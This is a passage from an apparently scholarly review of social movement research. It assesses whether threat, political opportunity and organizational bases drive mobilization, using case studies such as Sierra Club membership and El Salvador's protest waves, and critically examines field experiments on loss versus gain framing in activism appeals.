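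Results for other movements are mixed. Lee Crockett and Kane (2012), in *Mobilizing in Response to Threat*, studied ex-gay groups, which encourage people to renounce homosexuality. Perceived challenges to traditional morality helped explain where these groups formed, while resources and political opportunity explained little. Almeida lists Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement against economic inequality, as a response to economic threat. But Lindstedt, in *The mobilizing effect of threat and opportunity*, found weaker support for the idea that rising unemployment or falling incomes led people to form Occupy groups in their counties.

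### Environmental damage and environmental groups

In a 2011 study, Erik Johnson and Scott Frickel asked whether environmental damage leads people to found environmental organizations. They compared the founding rate of national organizations in the United States between 1962 and 1998 with measures of environmental damage. More wildlife protection groups formed when wildlife populations were falling, and more environmental health groups formed when air pollution was rising.

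This evidence is more convincing because the type of group matched the type of damage. If activism of every kind had become more popular, both types of group should have multiplied together, whatever was happening to birds or the air. Johnson, in *Environmental Movements*, likewise emphasizes that different parts of the movement responded to different signs of damage. However, a handful of people can found an organization, so the study shows little about how many others joined or stayed.

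Threat seems to be only part of the explanation. In *Building Environmentalism* (2012), which covers the whole twentieth century, Carmichael, Jenkins and Brulle also found a link between air pollution and new environmental organizations, but funding and political allies mattered too.

The best evidence on membership comes from *Growing the Green Giant* (Coley and Schachle, 2021), a study of the Sierra Club, one of the largest American environmental organizations. The study compared yearly changes in dues-paying membership from 1960 to 2016 with changes in emissions, politics and population. With the other factors held constant, a 10 percent rise in American carbon dioxide emissions was associated with about 8 percent more members. Membership also grew more under Republican presidents, whom environmentalists have generally seen as a threat since Ronald Reagan's presidency. Republican control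 of either house of Congress made no clear difference.

The emissions result is hard to interpret as a response to perceived danger. Few people know whether national emissions rose last year, and emissions tend to rise when the economy grows and more people can afford the dues. Coley and Schachle did control for unemployment, however, and it had no clear effect. The presidency is a more plausible signal of danger. Sierra Club membership rose by nearly 65,000, or more than a third, in 1981, Reagan's first year in office, and by another 80,000 the following year.

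Over whole decades the pattern is less tidy:

| Year | Members | Change over the decade | President's party for most of the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 16,066 | | |
| 1970 | 114,336 | +612% | Democratic |
| 1980 | 181,773 | +59% | Republican |
| 1990 | 629,532 | +246% | Republican |
| 2000 | 641,679 | +2% | Democratic |
| 2010 | 605,889 | −6% | Republican |

The club's membership grew fastest in percentage terms in the 1960s, mostly under Democratic presidents. The club had just dropped its rule that two existing members vouch for each new one, and interest in the environment was rising. Coley and Schachle also credit the first Earth Day in 1970, which they count as an opportunity, with attracting members. Threat explains the surges after 1980 much better than it explains how the club became a mass organization.

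### When expected losses shrink

If threat brings people into a movement, participation should fall when they expect to lose less. By Tilly's arithmetic, if a group lowers its estimate of the chance of catastrophe from one in ten to one in fifty, the threat falls to a fifth of its earlier size, even if the catastrophe would be just as bad. Participation need not fall by the same proportion. Tilly thought that a group is already doing all its resources allow well before it faces annihilation, so a very frightened group might keep working at full strength until much of the danger seemed to have passed.

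The Sierra Club's membership mostly stagnated or fell under friendlier administrations, although political opportunity theorists would expect such administrations to encourage activists. Membership barely grew in the 1990s, even as American emissions kept rising. Coley and Schachle attribute much of the stall to Bill Clinton's election, though the club was also divided over immigration at the time. It gained more than 90,000 members in George W. Bush's first year and lost nearly 60,000 between 2008 and 2009, when Barack Obama took office. By 2017, Donald Trump's first year as president, it reported more than 750,000 members.

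Membership fell under Clinton and Obama, but most members stayed. It rose in some of Obama's later years, when the club was fighting the Keystone XL oil pipeline. A specific policy threat can evidently keep people involved under a president they regard as an ally. But Coley and Schachle's figures don't measure how many members went to meetings or marches.

A movement also doesn't necessarily keep growing while the threat continues. Sierra Club membership peaked in 2004 and slipped during Bush's second term, although the president and most of the policies were the same. People may get used to a threat, or decide that their membership isn't helping.

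The militia movement is a harder case for the theory. According to *Militia Movement* (2020), a history by the Anti-Defamation League, the movement slumped in the early 2000s and grew quickly again from 2008. If lost jobs alone drove the movement, it should have grown in the early 2000s, because American manufacturing lost about three million jobs between 2000 and early 2004. The movement may have slumped because right-wing activists felt less threatened by the federal government with a Republican in the White House. Arrests in the 1990s and the terrorist attacks of September 2001, which directed anger at foreign enemies, may also have contributed. Economic loss can't by itself explain when militias declined, though it may help explain where they formed.

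### How a protection becomes the reference point

Once people are used to a protection, it becomes part of their reference point, so they no longer count it as a gain and see its removal as a new threat. In the earlier example, the family valued a new $100 subsidy at 57.5. If the government cancels it a few years later, the family experiences a loss of 129.5, more than twice what it felt it had gained. A protection that attracted only modest support during the campaign for it may therefore have many defenders when somebody tries to repeal it.

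Almeida (2010), in *Globalization and Collective Action*, describes many protests of this type in developing countries. Governments had expanded subsidies for food, housing, transport and other basics for about four decades, but began to withdraw them in the 1980s under agreements with international lenders. One study of 22 countries with major protests against austerity between 1976 and 1987 found that steep increases in the cost of living had set off 19 of them.

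In Costa Rica in 1983, people still used the old price of electricity as the reference point for their loss after four months of higher bills. The government had agreed with the International Monetary Fund in late 1982 to raise household electricity rates in stages, and the increases began in February 1983. By May, neighborhood groups were running a national campaign to restore the December 1982 rates. In early June they blocked major roads across the country until the government agreed to negotiate.

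Many of these campaigns were brief, even though the sense of loss was strong. Almeida attributes this to obstacles that governments in the 1980s put in the way of longer nonviolent campaigns. The demands may also have contributed, because a campaign to restore an old price has little left to do once the price comes down.

It is unclear how long people must have a protection before they treat it as normal. Almeida's later chapter refers only to rights that people have enjoyed for a substantial period. People presumably also have to notice the protection. They get an electricity bill every month, but the main benefit of an arms control treaty is a war that doesn't happen. Unless an organization or a politician keeps drawing attention to such a treaty, only a small circle of experts may feel its repeal as a loss.

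By the same logic, people can get used to a danger. Someone who has lived with nuclear missiles for thirty years may regard them as part of normal life and see only additional missiles as a change for the worse. A plan to deploy a few hundred more could then draw far more protesters than the thousands of missiles already in place.

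## The case that threat and opportunity work together through organizations

Threat and opportunity often arrive together, and some scholars think it is a mistake to ask which drives mobilization. Goldstone and Tilly (2001), in *Threat (and Opportunity)*, give the example of South Africa in the 1980s. Black activists had better prospects than in the previous decade because support from abroad was growing and black trade unions had become legal. The government's failed attempt to win over Indian and mixed-race citizens with separate parliaments also made it harder to repress everyone at once. Yet a 1983 law prompted local councils to raise rents, evict people who fell behind and demolish shacks, and in July 1985 the government declared a state of emergency.

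Mobilization accelerated through the decade, even though the authorities banned many community groups and detained thousands of activists without trial. Two overlapping alliances coordinated much of the resistance: the United Democratic Front, which brought together 575 organizations, and a new federation of trade unions. The political opening helps explain how these alliances could form, and the rents and evictions help explain why people wanted to join. But because threat and opportunity were both present, supporters of either theory could cite the case as evidence. Separating their effects requires a clearer account of how they might combine, and cases in which one was missing.

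### Weighing harm, hope and cost

In Goldstone and Tilly's framework, a group weighs its chance of success, the harm it expects if it does nothing, and the cost of acting. Their definition of threat covers both the harm and the cost, so a simplified version of the comparison keeps the two apart:

- p is how much the group thinks protest would raise its chance of success
- H is the harm it expects if it does nothing
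- C is the cost of protesting, such as lost wages or the risk of arrest

The group acts when p × H > C. (This assumes that success would prevent all of the harm and bring nothing else. If the group could also win something new, worth G, the left side becomes p × (H + G).)

Suppose a company plans to build a waste dump near each of two towns, and protesting would cost every household $50. In the first town, households expect the dump to cost them $1,000 each, but they think protest has only a 1 percent chance of stopping it. Protest is worth $10 to each household, so they stay at home. Then a new report triples the expected damage to $3,000. Protest is now worth $30, still less than it costs. In the second town, the expected damage is only $500, but people think protest has a 20 percent chance of success. Protest is worth $100 to each household, so they act, although the threat they face is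 now a sixth as large as the first town's.

Because the inequality multiplies threat by opportunity, the effect of each depends on the level of the other. An extra $1,000 of expected damage adds $10 to the value of protest in the first town and would add $200 in the second. Similarly, a small increase in the chance of success can matter a great deal to people who are badly threatened. If the first town's chance rose from 1 to 2 percent after the alarming report, protest would be worth $60 and the town would mobilize. The same increase before the report would not have been enough to mobilize it.

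Taken literally, the inequality predicts much more activism on catastrophic risk than there has ever been. Suppose a household values its losses in a nuclear war at $10 million and thinks the chance of war is 1 percent. Its expected harm is $100,000, so a campaign with a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing the war would be worth $100 to the household, twice the cost of taking part.

The prediction fails partly because a town doesn't decide as one person. If the second town has 10,000 households and each contributes equally to the 20 percent chance of success, protesting costs a household $50 but is worth only about one cent to it. Organizations help close this gap. A union or a church can share out the costs, and its members notice who stays away. Even a winnable campaign looks hopeless to people who don't believe others will turn up, and an organization can give them a reason to believe it.

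### How an opening in El Salvador outlasted itself

Threat and opportunity can also work together when they come years apart. Almeida (2003), in *Opportunity organizations and threat-induced contention*, used records of protest events, archives and secondary sources to study two waves of protest in El Salvador between 1962 and 1981. The regime was authoritarian throughout, but how much it tolerated changed considerably.

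The regime first allowed competitive elections and gave outsiders some access to institutions. Its challengers used this opening to set up durable civic organizations, which at first campaigned for reform. Later the regime closed the opening through the fraudulent elections of the 1970s and growing repression, and people also blamed the state for economic problems. Organizations left over from the opening then became more radical and carried a second wave of protest that was more disruptive and more violent, whereas political opportunity theory would predict less protest at this point.

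The argument about sequence explains both waves better than either theory alone. Threat does little to explain the first wave, which came when the regime was loosening its control, and opportunity does little to explain the second, which came when the regime was tightening it. In Almeida's account, the opening affected protest long after it had ended because it left organizations behind. A researcher who compared each year's protest only with that year's political conditions would miss this delayed effect.

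The study covers only El Salvador, which went through the sequence once, so it can't show how often an opening followed by a crackdown produces such a wave. It is also unclear how far the argument applies to established democracies. The opening in El Salvador mattered because people had previously found it hard to organize at all. American environmentalists can found a group under any president, and the Sierra Club's membership records show that it mostly failed to grow under friendly ones. Movements like theirs may build more of their organizational base under hostile presidents than under friendly ones.

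### Opposition to pipelines in developing countries

Comparing similar projects offers a better test, especially if some of them met little resistance. In *Site Fights*, Boudet, McAdam and colleagues (2010) compared 11 oil and gas pipelines that ran through 16 developing countries to find which conditions were associated with political and legal opposition, including both marches and lawsuits.

They used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions when there are too few cases for ordinary statistics. Researchers score each case from 0 to 1 on how fully it fits a description, such as "the project had Western funding" or "people mobilized against it". A condition counts as necessary if cases with strong mobilization consistently have it. A case's score for a combination is the lowest of its separate scores, so a pipeline that scores 0.9 for opportunity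 and 0.2 for threat scores only 0.2 for having both. Averaging would have given it 0.55, even though threat was nearly absent.

Western funding and public consultation were both necessary for mobilization, and Boudet and colleagues regard both as political opportunities. Presumably Western lenders give opponents somebody to embarrass or petition, while a consultation gives them information and a place to meet. Mobilization was more likely when the host country received no compensation for its part in the project. The pattern also included some environmental or social risk, but the risk did not have to be very large.

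This is roughly what the inequality predicts. A modest threat can be enough to prompt opposition when opponents have a realistic chance of being heard. The inequality also suggests that a small hazard may attract more opposition than a large one if only the small one has a decision maker opponents can reach.

The result for public consultation may partly reflect reverse causation, because a company has more reason to consult people when it expects trouble. The number of cases is also small. Just four yes-or-no conditions (Western funding, consultation, compensation and risk) can combine in 16 ways, so 11 pipelines leave at least five combinations unobserved. A different set of pipelines might have pointed to a different combination.

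### Twenty American communities that could have mobilized

In *Explaining Variation in the Level of Opposition to Energy Projects*, McAdam and Boudet (2012) chose their cases before knowing whether anybody had protested. They studied 20 American communities where developers had proposed a major energy project, such as a liquefied natural gas terminal. Federal officials considered the environmental risks serious enough to require a formal review, so each community had received a public warning. Unlike a history of a famous movement, this sample could include communities where nobody protested.

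In *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, McAdam reports that only one of the 20 communities produced an opposition movement, which was mild and brief. That community had 24 of the 28 protests, so at least 15 of the other 19 had none. Nobody was arrested or injured at any of the protests. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project as a source of jobs.

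The count depends on what qualifies as a movement. *To Act or Not to Act*, which also examines 20 communities facing disputed energy projects, finds movements in ten. If these are the same communities, at least five of the ten movements held no protests, since no more than five communities had any. Those movements must have opposed the projects in other ways that would still count as mobilization, perhaps through hearings, petitions or the courts. Even on the higher count, half the communities didn't mobilize against a hazard that the government had formally recognized.

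McAdam concludes that objective threat poorly predicts whether a movement will form, and that scholars should study how people come to share a perception of threat or opportunity. The first conclusion follows from the evidence. The second is plausible, but such studies need a separate measure of what people believed before they acted. Otherwise a researcher may infer from a town's protest that residents felt threatened, and then use that feeling to explain the protest.

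An older experiment examined more closely how people move from a shared wrong to joint action. In 1982 William Gamson, Bruce Fireman and Steven Rytina published a study of 33 groups of strangers whom they had paid to discuss community standards on camera. According to McAdam, the participants learned that an oil company wanted to take a gas station away from its owner for supposed immorality. The person running the session pressed them increasingly hard to make statements supporting the company, until the research was obviously a sham. Just under half of the groups resisted.

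The groups that resisted had come to see the session as an injustice, but McAdam thinks many of the others struggled because their members did not already feel that they belonged together. This interpretation is reasonable, though repeating the experiment with friends or coworkers would test it directly.

### What an organizational base adds

Most people who might join a movement already belong to a group, such as a congregation, a union or a sports club. McAdam argues that movements usually grow by taking over such a group, because creating a new identity and a new organization is much harder. He calls this process "social appropriation". It requires persuasion, since most groups exist for some other purpose and their members like them that way.

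Black churches in the American South are the standard example, but they were not natural centers of protest. Many observers considered them conservative and more concerned with the afterlife than with politics, and conservative clergy remained an obstacle in Mississippi even at the height of the civil rights movement. In Montgomery, Alabama, leading ministers redefined Christian duty to include staying off segregated buses. McAdam suspects that the standing of the person who proposes such a change matters more than the wording, but calls this informed speculation because hardly anyone has studied it.

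The strongest evidence that an organizational base sustains mobilization comes from the immigrant rights marches of 2006. Congress was considering a bill that would have imposed harsher criminal penalties on immigrants without legal status. Between February and May, people demonstrated in hundreds of American cities and towns, and some rallies reportedly drew as many as a million people. Almeida cites a study in which Irene Bloemraad, Kim Voss and Taeku Lee found that the locations of the marches closely matched those of the 2003 immigrant freedom rides, an earlier campaign that had left behind contacts and experience.

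The other study, by Mora (2016), compared four low-income cities in California's Central Valley. Those with denser networks of activist organizations before 2006 stayed mobilized much longer than the others. The same bill threatened immigrants in all four cities at the same time, so the size of the policy threat can't easily explain the difference. But four cities is a small sample, and cities with many activist groups may differ in other ways, such as having more sympathetic officials or residents who had lived there longer.

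The marches also complicate McAdam's view that threats rarely set off movements for the rights of disadvantaged groups, who live with threats every day and respond mainly to opportunities. Immigrants without legal status had long lived with the possibility of deportation, yet huge numbers of people marched against a specific bill, perhaps because it would have made these immigrants' situation worse than they were used to.

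Research on other threats gives similar results. In Central America, Almeida found more protest against free-market reforms in municipalities that had universities, labor associations, left-wing opposition parties, highways and government offices. Some of these help people organize, but others may matter for different reasons. Protesters can block highways, and a town with a strong left-wing party probably disliked the reforms more to begin with. In the United States, Andrew Martin and Marc Dixon found that workers struck more forcefully against economic restructuring in states with stronger unions.

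The Occupy movement prided itself on having no formal structure, but it still benefited from existing organizations. Ion Bogdan Vasi and Chan Suh studied the spread of its encampments across more than 900 American cities and found that universities and progressive communities helped by supplying meeting places and informal contacts. Their evidence is about where the camps started. Of all these studies, only the one of the Central Valley is directly about how long people stayed involved, which matters most for a danger that may last for decades.

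### Whether a theory with so many factors can be tested

The complaint that political opportunity is too elastic a concept applies even more to a theory that adds threat, perception and organization. A researcher can explain protest by whichever factors were present, and its absence by whichever was missing. Using data on the civil rights movement, Meyer and Minkoff (2004) show that results depend on how researchers define opportunity and on whether they try to explain protest, new organizations or changes in policy.

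Scholars also draw the boundaries between the factors differently. Most political opportunity theorists count powerful allies as an opportunity, but Almeida moves them into the organizational base, partly because activists can seek out allies for themselves. That reason is sensible, but the change means that one of the better results for political opportunity, the finding that allies raised membership in the Townsend clubs, would now support a different part of the theory without any new data. Goldstone avoids this problem by starting with the worldwide spread of democratic institutions rather than a list of opportunities. Scholars can observe that spread without knowing anything about protest, and Goldstone then asks how it is likely to affect movements.

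Defenders can reply that the combined theory makes falsifiable claims about order and interaction. Almeida's argument about El Salvador implies that a crackdown should provoke more sustained protest where a political opening has recently allowed people to organize than where the regime has always been closed. If countries without an earlier opening resisted just as strongly, the argument would be wrong. To test this, researchers would need to date the openings and count the organizations before looking at the protests.

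The claim that threat and organization reinforce each other is also testable. Suppose researchers measure turnout per thousand residents in four kinds of town:

| | Little threat | Serious threat |
|---|---|---|
| Few organizations | 2 | 5 |
| Many organizations | 6 | ? |

Threat alone adds 3 to turnout, and organizations alone add 4. If these effects add up, towns with both should have a turnout of 2 + 3 + 4, or 9. A turnout near 9 would count against the idea that threat and organizations depend on each other, whereas a turnout of 25 would strongly support it, since 16 of the 25 would come from the combination.

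We can't fill in this table from research on the 2006 marches, because the bill threatened immigrants everywhere, so there were no unthreatened cities for comparison. The research suggests that organizations help people keep going under threat, but not that they matter more under threat than in quieter times. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same cities from before the bill until well after the marches and record who kept taking part.

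## Does fear of loss move people more than hope of gain?

Comparing towns, pipelines or presidencies can't isolate the effect of threat, because they differ in too many other ways. Researchers can come closer with experiments that send similar people messages about either a possible loss or a possible gain and count how many act. If losses weigh more than gains, as Tilly suspected and prospect theory implies, warnings should bring in more donations and letters than messages about gains. So far the evidence for this is thin, and people's belief that acting together works seems to matter at least as much.

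### Nine thousand letters in Ohio

Miller and Krosnick (2004), in *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism*, tested the idea with real fundraising letters for the Ohio branch of NARAL, an abortion rights group. They picked 9,000 registered Democratic women who had not joined NARAL and who lived in the six Franklin County zip codes with the most members. They randomly assigned each woman one of three letters.

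All the women received letters describing obstacles to abortion in Ohio, NARAL's past victories and the benefits of membership. The control letter contained little else. In the threat letter, Miller and Krosnick added that powerful members of Congress were working to ban abortion except when pregnancy endangered a woman's life, to outlaw one abortion procedure, and to stop women in the military from paying for abortions abroad. In the opportunity letter, they wrote instead that powerful members of Congress were working to remove restrictions, such as waiting periods and limits on insurance coverage. Congress was considering both sets of proposals at the time. Every letter asked for a donation and came with a postcard urging President Bill Clinton to support abortion rights. Recipients could sign the postcard and return it for NARAL to deliver.

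The post office sent back 1,322 letters, so about 7,700 presumably arrived.

| Letter | Donors | Donation rate | Signed postcards | Postcard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 6 | 0.23% | 28 | 1.08% |
| Threat | 11 | 0.43% | 23 | 0.91% |
| Opportunity | 10 | 0.39% | 39 | 1.52% |

Miller and Krosnick's threat letter brought in eleven donors and their opportunity letter brought in ten. They compared each letter with a control letter, and eleven donors were just enough to pass their significance test while ten were just too few. They therefore concluded that threat increased donations and opportunity did not. The test was also lenient, since it counted only differences in the expected direction and would find an effect one time in ten when there was none.

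The donation result is weak evidence. If the threat letter had made no difference, and each of the 17 donors in the threat and control groups had been equally likely to be in either, at least 11 would still have landed in the threat group about one time in six. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between donation rates of 0.23 and 0.43 percent at the usual standard of statistical significance, Miller and Krosnick would have needed about 12,600 delivered letters of each kind, roughly five times as many as they had. Distinguishing 0.43 percent from 0.39 percent would take more than 300,000 of each.

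The control letter opened by claiming that safe abortions were harder to get than at any time since the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a policy threat to a letter that was already alarming.

Miller and Krosnick think their result understates the effect of threat, because these women had received many NARAL letters before and had never given. They may be right, but that doesn't make 11 donors stronger evidence. Earlier surveys also supported their view, finding that people who saw a policy threat gave more to interest groups, while those who saw an opportunity did not. Those surveys relied on what people said they had given or would give, so a field experiment seemed worth doing.

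### Free riding and the value of good news

Miller and Krosnick had predicted that threat would also increase the number of postcards, but the threat letter produced fewer than the control letter, and the opportunity letter produced the most. The gap between 39 postcards and 23 is the most striking difference in the experiment, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 6 percent of the time.

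Miller and Krosnick suggest that people choose the action that suits the situation. Someone who learns of a bill they oppose may think the best defense is an organization that can lobby and recruit, since Congress can override a president's veto. Someone who learns of a bill they support may want a sympathetic president to publicly support it too. This is a guess, since they didn't ask the women what they believed, and the part about the veto is not very convincing. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a sympathetic president would seem at least as useful for stopping a bad bill as for supporting a good one.

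They had expected good news to be less motivating partly because of free riding. If powerful people are already working for a change you want, you will benefit whether or not you help, so you may spend your money elsewhere. Psychologists describe a similar tendency, social loafing, in which people put less effort into a shared goal when they believe others are working on it.

This is awkward for political opportunity theory, because powerful allies are on Tarrow's list of openings. Yet the same news can encourage or discourage people, depending on how much difference they think their own side's effort would make. Suppose supporters see a bill's prospects like this:

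| Situation | Chance without a campaign | Chance with a campaign | Difference a campaign makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No powerful sponsors | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Some powerful sponsors | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Sponsors have nearly enough votes | 95% | 98% | 3 points |

The bill's prospects improve with each row, but the case for campaigning is strongest in the middle. News of allies should draw people in when it makes a hopeless campaign seem winnable, but lead them to drop out when it makes success seem certain. Likewise, people who hear that officials have a danger under control may conclude that their own effort would add little, even if they still think the danger is serious.

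The opportunity letter brought in four more donations than the control letter, so the Ohio results show no sign that having allies in Congress discouraged donors. People had little to gain by leaving the postcards to somebody else, because signing one took a moment and NARAL supplied the return envelope.

### Loss and gain in phone calls

*Do Negatively Framed Messages Motivate Political Participation?* (Mann, Arceneaux and Nickerson, 2019) reports four field experiments with many more responses. In each, callers read some people a script about what they stood to lose and others a script about what they stood to gain.

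The weekend before the 2010 election, callers in four states asked some people to vote so that "we can avoid job loss" and others to vote so that "we can improve the economy." Public records later showed who had voted. In the other three experiments, an advocacy organization phoned likely supporters in one state, told them that the governor wanted to weaken an environmental rule, and offered to connect them to the governor's office during the call. Some heard about the pollution that weakening the rule would cause, and others about the clean water or new jobs that keeping it would bring.

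| Experiment | Action | Gain script | Loss script |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2010, election | Voted | 37.2% | 38.0% |
| December 2011, carbon pollution rule | Agreed to be connected | 20.8% | 19.3% |
| January 2012, oil and gas waste rule | Agreed to be connected | 20.2% | 26.0% |
| April 2012, same waste rule | Agreed to be connected | 22.9% | 23.3% |

Only the January result was statistically significant, and it did not recur when the callers used the same scripts three months later on about twice as many people. Mann and colleagues found no difference in news coverage or political context that would explain the change, and suspect that the January result was luck. Across all four experiments, the loss scripts did better by an average of 0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points.

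The result for calls to the governor alone is less certain. Loss framing had an average advantage of 1.3 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. These experiments therefore can't exclude an advantage of 5 points, which would mean nearly a quarter more calls. Loss framing could still be useful to a campaign, but it clearly isn't twice as powerful as gain framing, contrary to what someone might naively expect from the 2.25 estimate in prospect theory.

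These experiments also don't quite compare threat with opportunity. Everyone who got a call about the environmental rules learned that the governor wanted to weaken them, and only the description of what was at stake differed. The results suggest that once people know a protection is in danger, it matters little whether a caller talks about losing it or keeping it. They don't show how many people would have called the governor if nobody had threatened the rules.

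About 1.5 percent of the 60,619 households on the callers' list were connected, almost exactly the postcard rate for the opportunity letter. The rate among people the callers reached was much higher, at more than a fifth, compared with the 1 percent or so who signed postcards in Ohio, but the callers reached only a small share of their list.

### Why a warning may need a reason for hope

Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline concluded in 2019 that appeals framed around losses can stifle activism. A warning might do this by making a problem look too big for anyone to solve.

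Vasi and Macy (2003) studied this problem in two laboratory experiments, reported in *The Mobilizer's Dilemma*. Organizers have to convince people both that their effort will make a difference and that they shouldn't leave the work to others. Warning of a crisis makes the need for effort obvious, but it can also make people doubt that effort will help. Vasi and Macy presented members of a large group with a shared resource that was running out, gave them different messages, and measured how much they limited their harvest. According to *Rising to the Challenge*, a conference paper by Cruz Nichols on Latino political participation, participants responded to the crisis only if they were also told that their joint effort could succeed. Restraint in a laboratory game is very different from protest, since it requires no meetings, marches or risk of arrest.

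In 2016, Cruz Nichols tested a similar combination on political action in an online experiment with 1,015 Latino adults in the United States. Some read an alert about a Senate proposal to end birthright citizenship for the children of undocumented immigrants. Others read about a proposal to give undocumented immigrants a path to citizenship, and others read about both. A control group read about messaging apps. Everyone could then send an electronic postcard to their senators.

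Reading about either proposal alone had no detectable effect on whether people sent a postcard, but reading about both increased the share who did by about 10 percentage points. People who read about both were also somewhat more likely to say they would march or discuss politics with friends, but no more likely to say they would volunteer. Reading about the opportunity alone reduced people's stated intention to vote by about 5 points, which is consistent with free riding.

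The combined alert gave people two bills to write about instead of one, which might account for some of the extra postcards. That explanation is less likely because Cruz Nichols reports that the result held in a later check, where every alert covered two issues and was the same length.

Reading about the threat alone made participants more likely to think that federal proposals would make life harder for undocumented immigrants, and reading about the opportunity alone made them less likely to. Participants who read about both gave about the same ratings as the control group. They acted more without perceiving more danger overall, perhaps because each proposal gave them a definite outcome to fight for or against.

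A second experiment, in late 2017, makes the answer less clear. Cruz Nichols asked 1,351 Latino adults to write about a time when the immigration debate had made them feel fearful, hopeful or both. In the full sample, fear and hope together had no clear effect on any outcome, while fear alone increased postcards. Among Democrats, the combination increased discussion and volunteering, but again not postcards. The analysis left out more than a quarter of the participants, mostly because they wrote almost nothing. If some prompts were harder to answer than others, the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable. President Donald Trump had also recently announced the end of a program protecting immigrants who had arrived as children, which probably meant that many participants were already afraid when the experiment began.

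Fear and threat are also different, although campaigners often treat them as the same. In the 2016 experiment, people who read about the threat reported less hope than the control group, but not measurably more fear. Miller found in earlier work that anxiety is unrelated to the belief that policy may get worse, and that this belief affects political behavior independently of anxiety. So a person can stay calm about a serious threat and still act on it.

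More fear doesn't always bring more action. Cruz Nichols cites a study by Marian Azab and Wayne Santoro of Arab Americans in the Detroit area, in which people with moderate fear were the most likely to have protested and people with a great deal of fear were less likely to. This was a survey, so it can't show that fear caused the difference, but the result fits the idea that fear motivates people until they start to feel powerless or protesting itself looks dangerous.

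### Seventeen climate messages

Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) compared far more messages in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*. A megastudy is a large experiment that tests many approaches at once on the same outcomes. They invited researchers to submit ideas, chose 17, and assigned each of 31,324 people in the United States to one of these or to a control group that watched a video about tying knots. The sample roughly matched the population by age, race and ethnicity but had a higher share of women.

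Most of the messages took about five minutes. Afterward, participants could sign up for newsletters, share a video, sign a petition, write to their representative, or donate money the researchers provided. They also rated their commitment to actions such as attending a climate march. Goldwert and colleagues combined these responses into scores for public, political and financial advocacy. The table gives the effects of five messages compared with the control group, in points on a 100-point scale. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically distinguishable from zero, before correction for the number of tests.

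| Message | What participants learned | Public | Political | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective efficacy and emotional benefits | Joint action works, and taking part brings friendship and happiness | +10 | +6 | +6 |
| Binding moral foundations | Climate change is spoiling America's pure and sacred landscapes | +8 | +5 | +6 |
| Threat, injustice and efficacy | Disasters will hurt vulnerable people most, but there are solutions | +6 | +4 | +4 |
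| Global health threat | Climate change endangers people's health | +5 | +2* | +4 |
| Co-benefits | Climate action brings jobs, better health and cheaper energy | +2* | +1* | +1* |

These results suggest that hope of gain and hope that action will work have different effects. The efficacy message, about whether action works, had the largest effect, while the co-benefits message, about gains from climate policy, had almost none. Loss also seems to have moved people more than gain, since the messages about threats to health and the loss of sacred landscapes both had larger effects than the one promising jobs and cheaper energy. But the messages differed in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence about loss and gain than the phone scripts provide.

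The emotional part of the efficacy message may also reduce free riding. A successful campaign makes the climate safer even for people who don't take part, but only participants make friends at the meetings. In follow-up experiments, Goldwert and colleagues found that efficacy and positive emotion worked better together than either did alone.

None of the messages used fear alone. People who read about disasters also read about solutions, and the health message ended by telling people they had the power to reduce the harm. The megastudy therefore can't show how people respond to only a warning.

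The efficacy message had another advantage over the others. Its participants learned that sharing videos, writing to officials, donating and marching all help, shortly before the researchers invited them to do or commit to those things. Some may have complied because the researchers had just told them to. The researchers also measured belief in efficacy after these decisions, so people who had just signed a petition may have convinced themselves that petitions work.

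The messages ranked differently on the most demanding political action, writing a letter for the researchers to deliver to one's representative. Goldwert and Vlasceanu report in the megastudy's supplement that 41 percent of the control group wrote one, compared with about 46 percent of people who had read the message combining threat, injustice and efficacy. The message about efficacy and emotional benefits raised the figure only to about 43 percent, which could easily be chance. The best result, about 47 percent, came from a message that climate change threatens the American way of life and that protecting nature is patriotic. People who had read about the threat to health wrote slightly fewer letters than the control group, though this may also be chance.

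The efficacy message again increased commitment to attend a climate march the most, by 8 points. The message combining threat, injustice and efficacy added only 2 points, and the patriotic message almost nothing. A campaign that needs letters may therefore need a different message from one that needs marchers, as Miller and Krosnick suspected from their postcards. But with 17 messages and so many outcomes, some of these differences are bound to be due to chance.

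An earlier megastudy also found that the most effective message depended on the action being measured. It covered more than 59,000 people in 63 countries, according to Anthropocene magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). According to Goldwert and colleagues, messages designed to arouse negative emotions were the most effective at getting people to share climate information on social media. Writing a letter to a future generation increased policy support the most. No message got people to put more effort into a tedious task that paid for planting trees. Alarming messages may therefore be good at getting people to share information without getting them to do much work.

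### From a single response to years of activism

Goldwert and colleagues contacted their participants again two weeks later. About a quarter replied, and advocacy did not differ detectably between the control group and any other group. The researchers rightly warn that this sample was too small to rule out lasting effects. But cutting a sample to a quarter of its size only about doubles the margin of error, so an effect that was still 10 points would probably have shown up. Even the best message had probably lost some of its effect within the two weeks.

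Such messages can still be useful. If the threat letter in Ohio did raise the donation rate by 0.2 percentage points, a million letters would bring in 2,000 extra donors. Whether those donors strengthen a movement depends on how many of them stay. Suppose an alarming campaign recruits 1,000 people, of whom 40 percent renew each year, while a hopeful campaign recruits 600, of whom 70 percent renew. The hopeful campaign would have 420 members after one year, against 400 for the alarming one, and 206 against 64 after three years. Someone who counted only first donations would wrongly conclude that the alarming campaign had done better. These renewal rates are invented because none of the experiments measured real ones.

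Miller and Krosnick suspect that threat may be better at recruiting members than at keeping them active. If an organization keeps announcing emergencies, supporters may decide that it is ineffective or manipulative, which they call "threat fatigue." The Sierra Club's slump in George W. Bush's second term fits this hypothesis, which they leave for others to test, though the club's growth during the Keystone XL fight suggests that tired supporters can still respond to a new threat. Threat fatigue would be a particular problem for campaigns on catastrophic risk, where the danger may stay much the same for decades.

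A message also can't reproduce a real change in policy. The people who rushed to join the Sierra Club in 1981 had presumably seen months of news about the Reagan administration, heard from worried friends, and received appeals from an organization ready to sign them up. The small effects of a letter or a phone script are consistent with that surge, but they make it less likely that frightening wording alone would have produced it.

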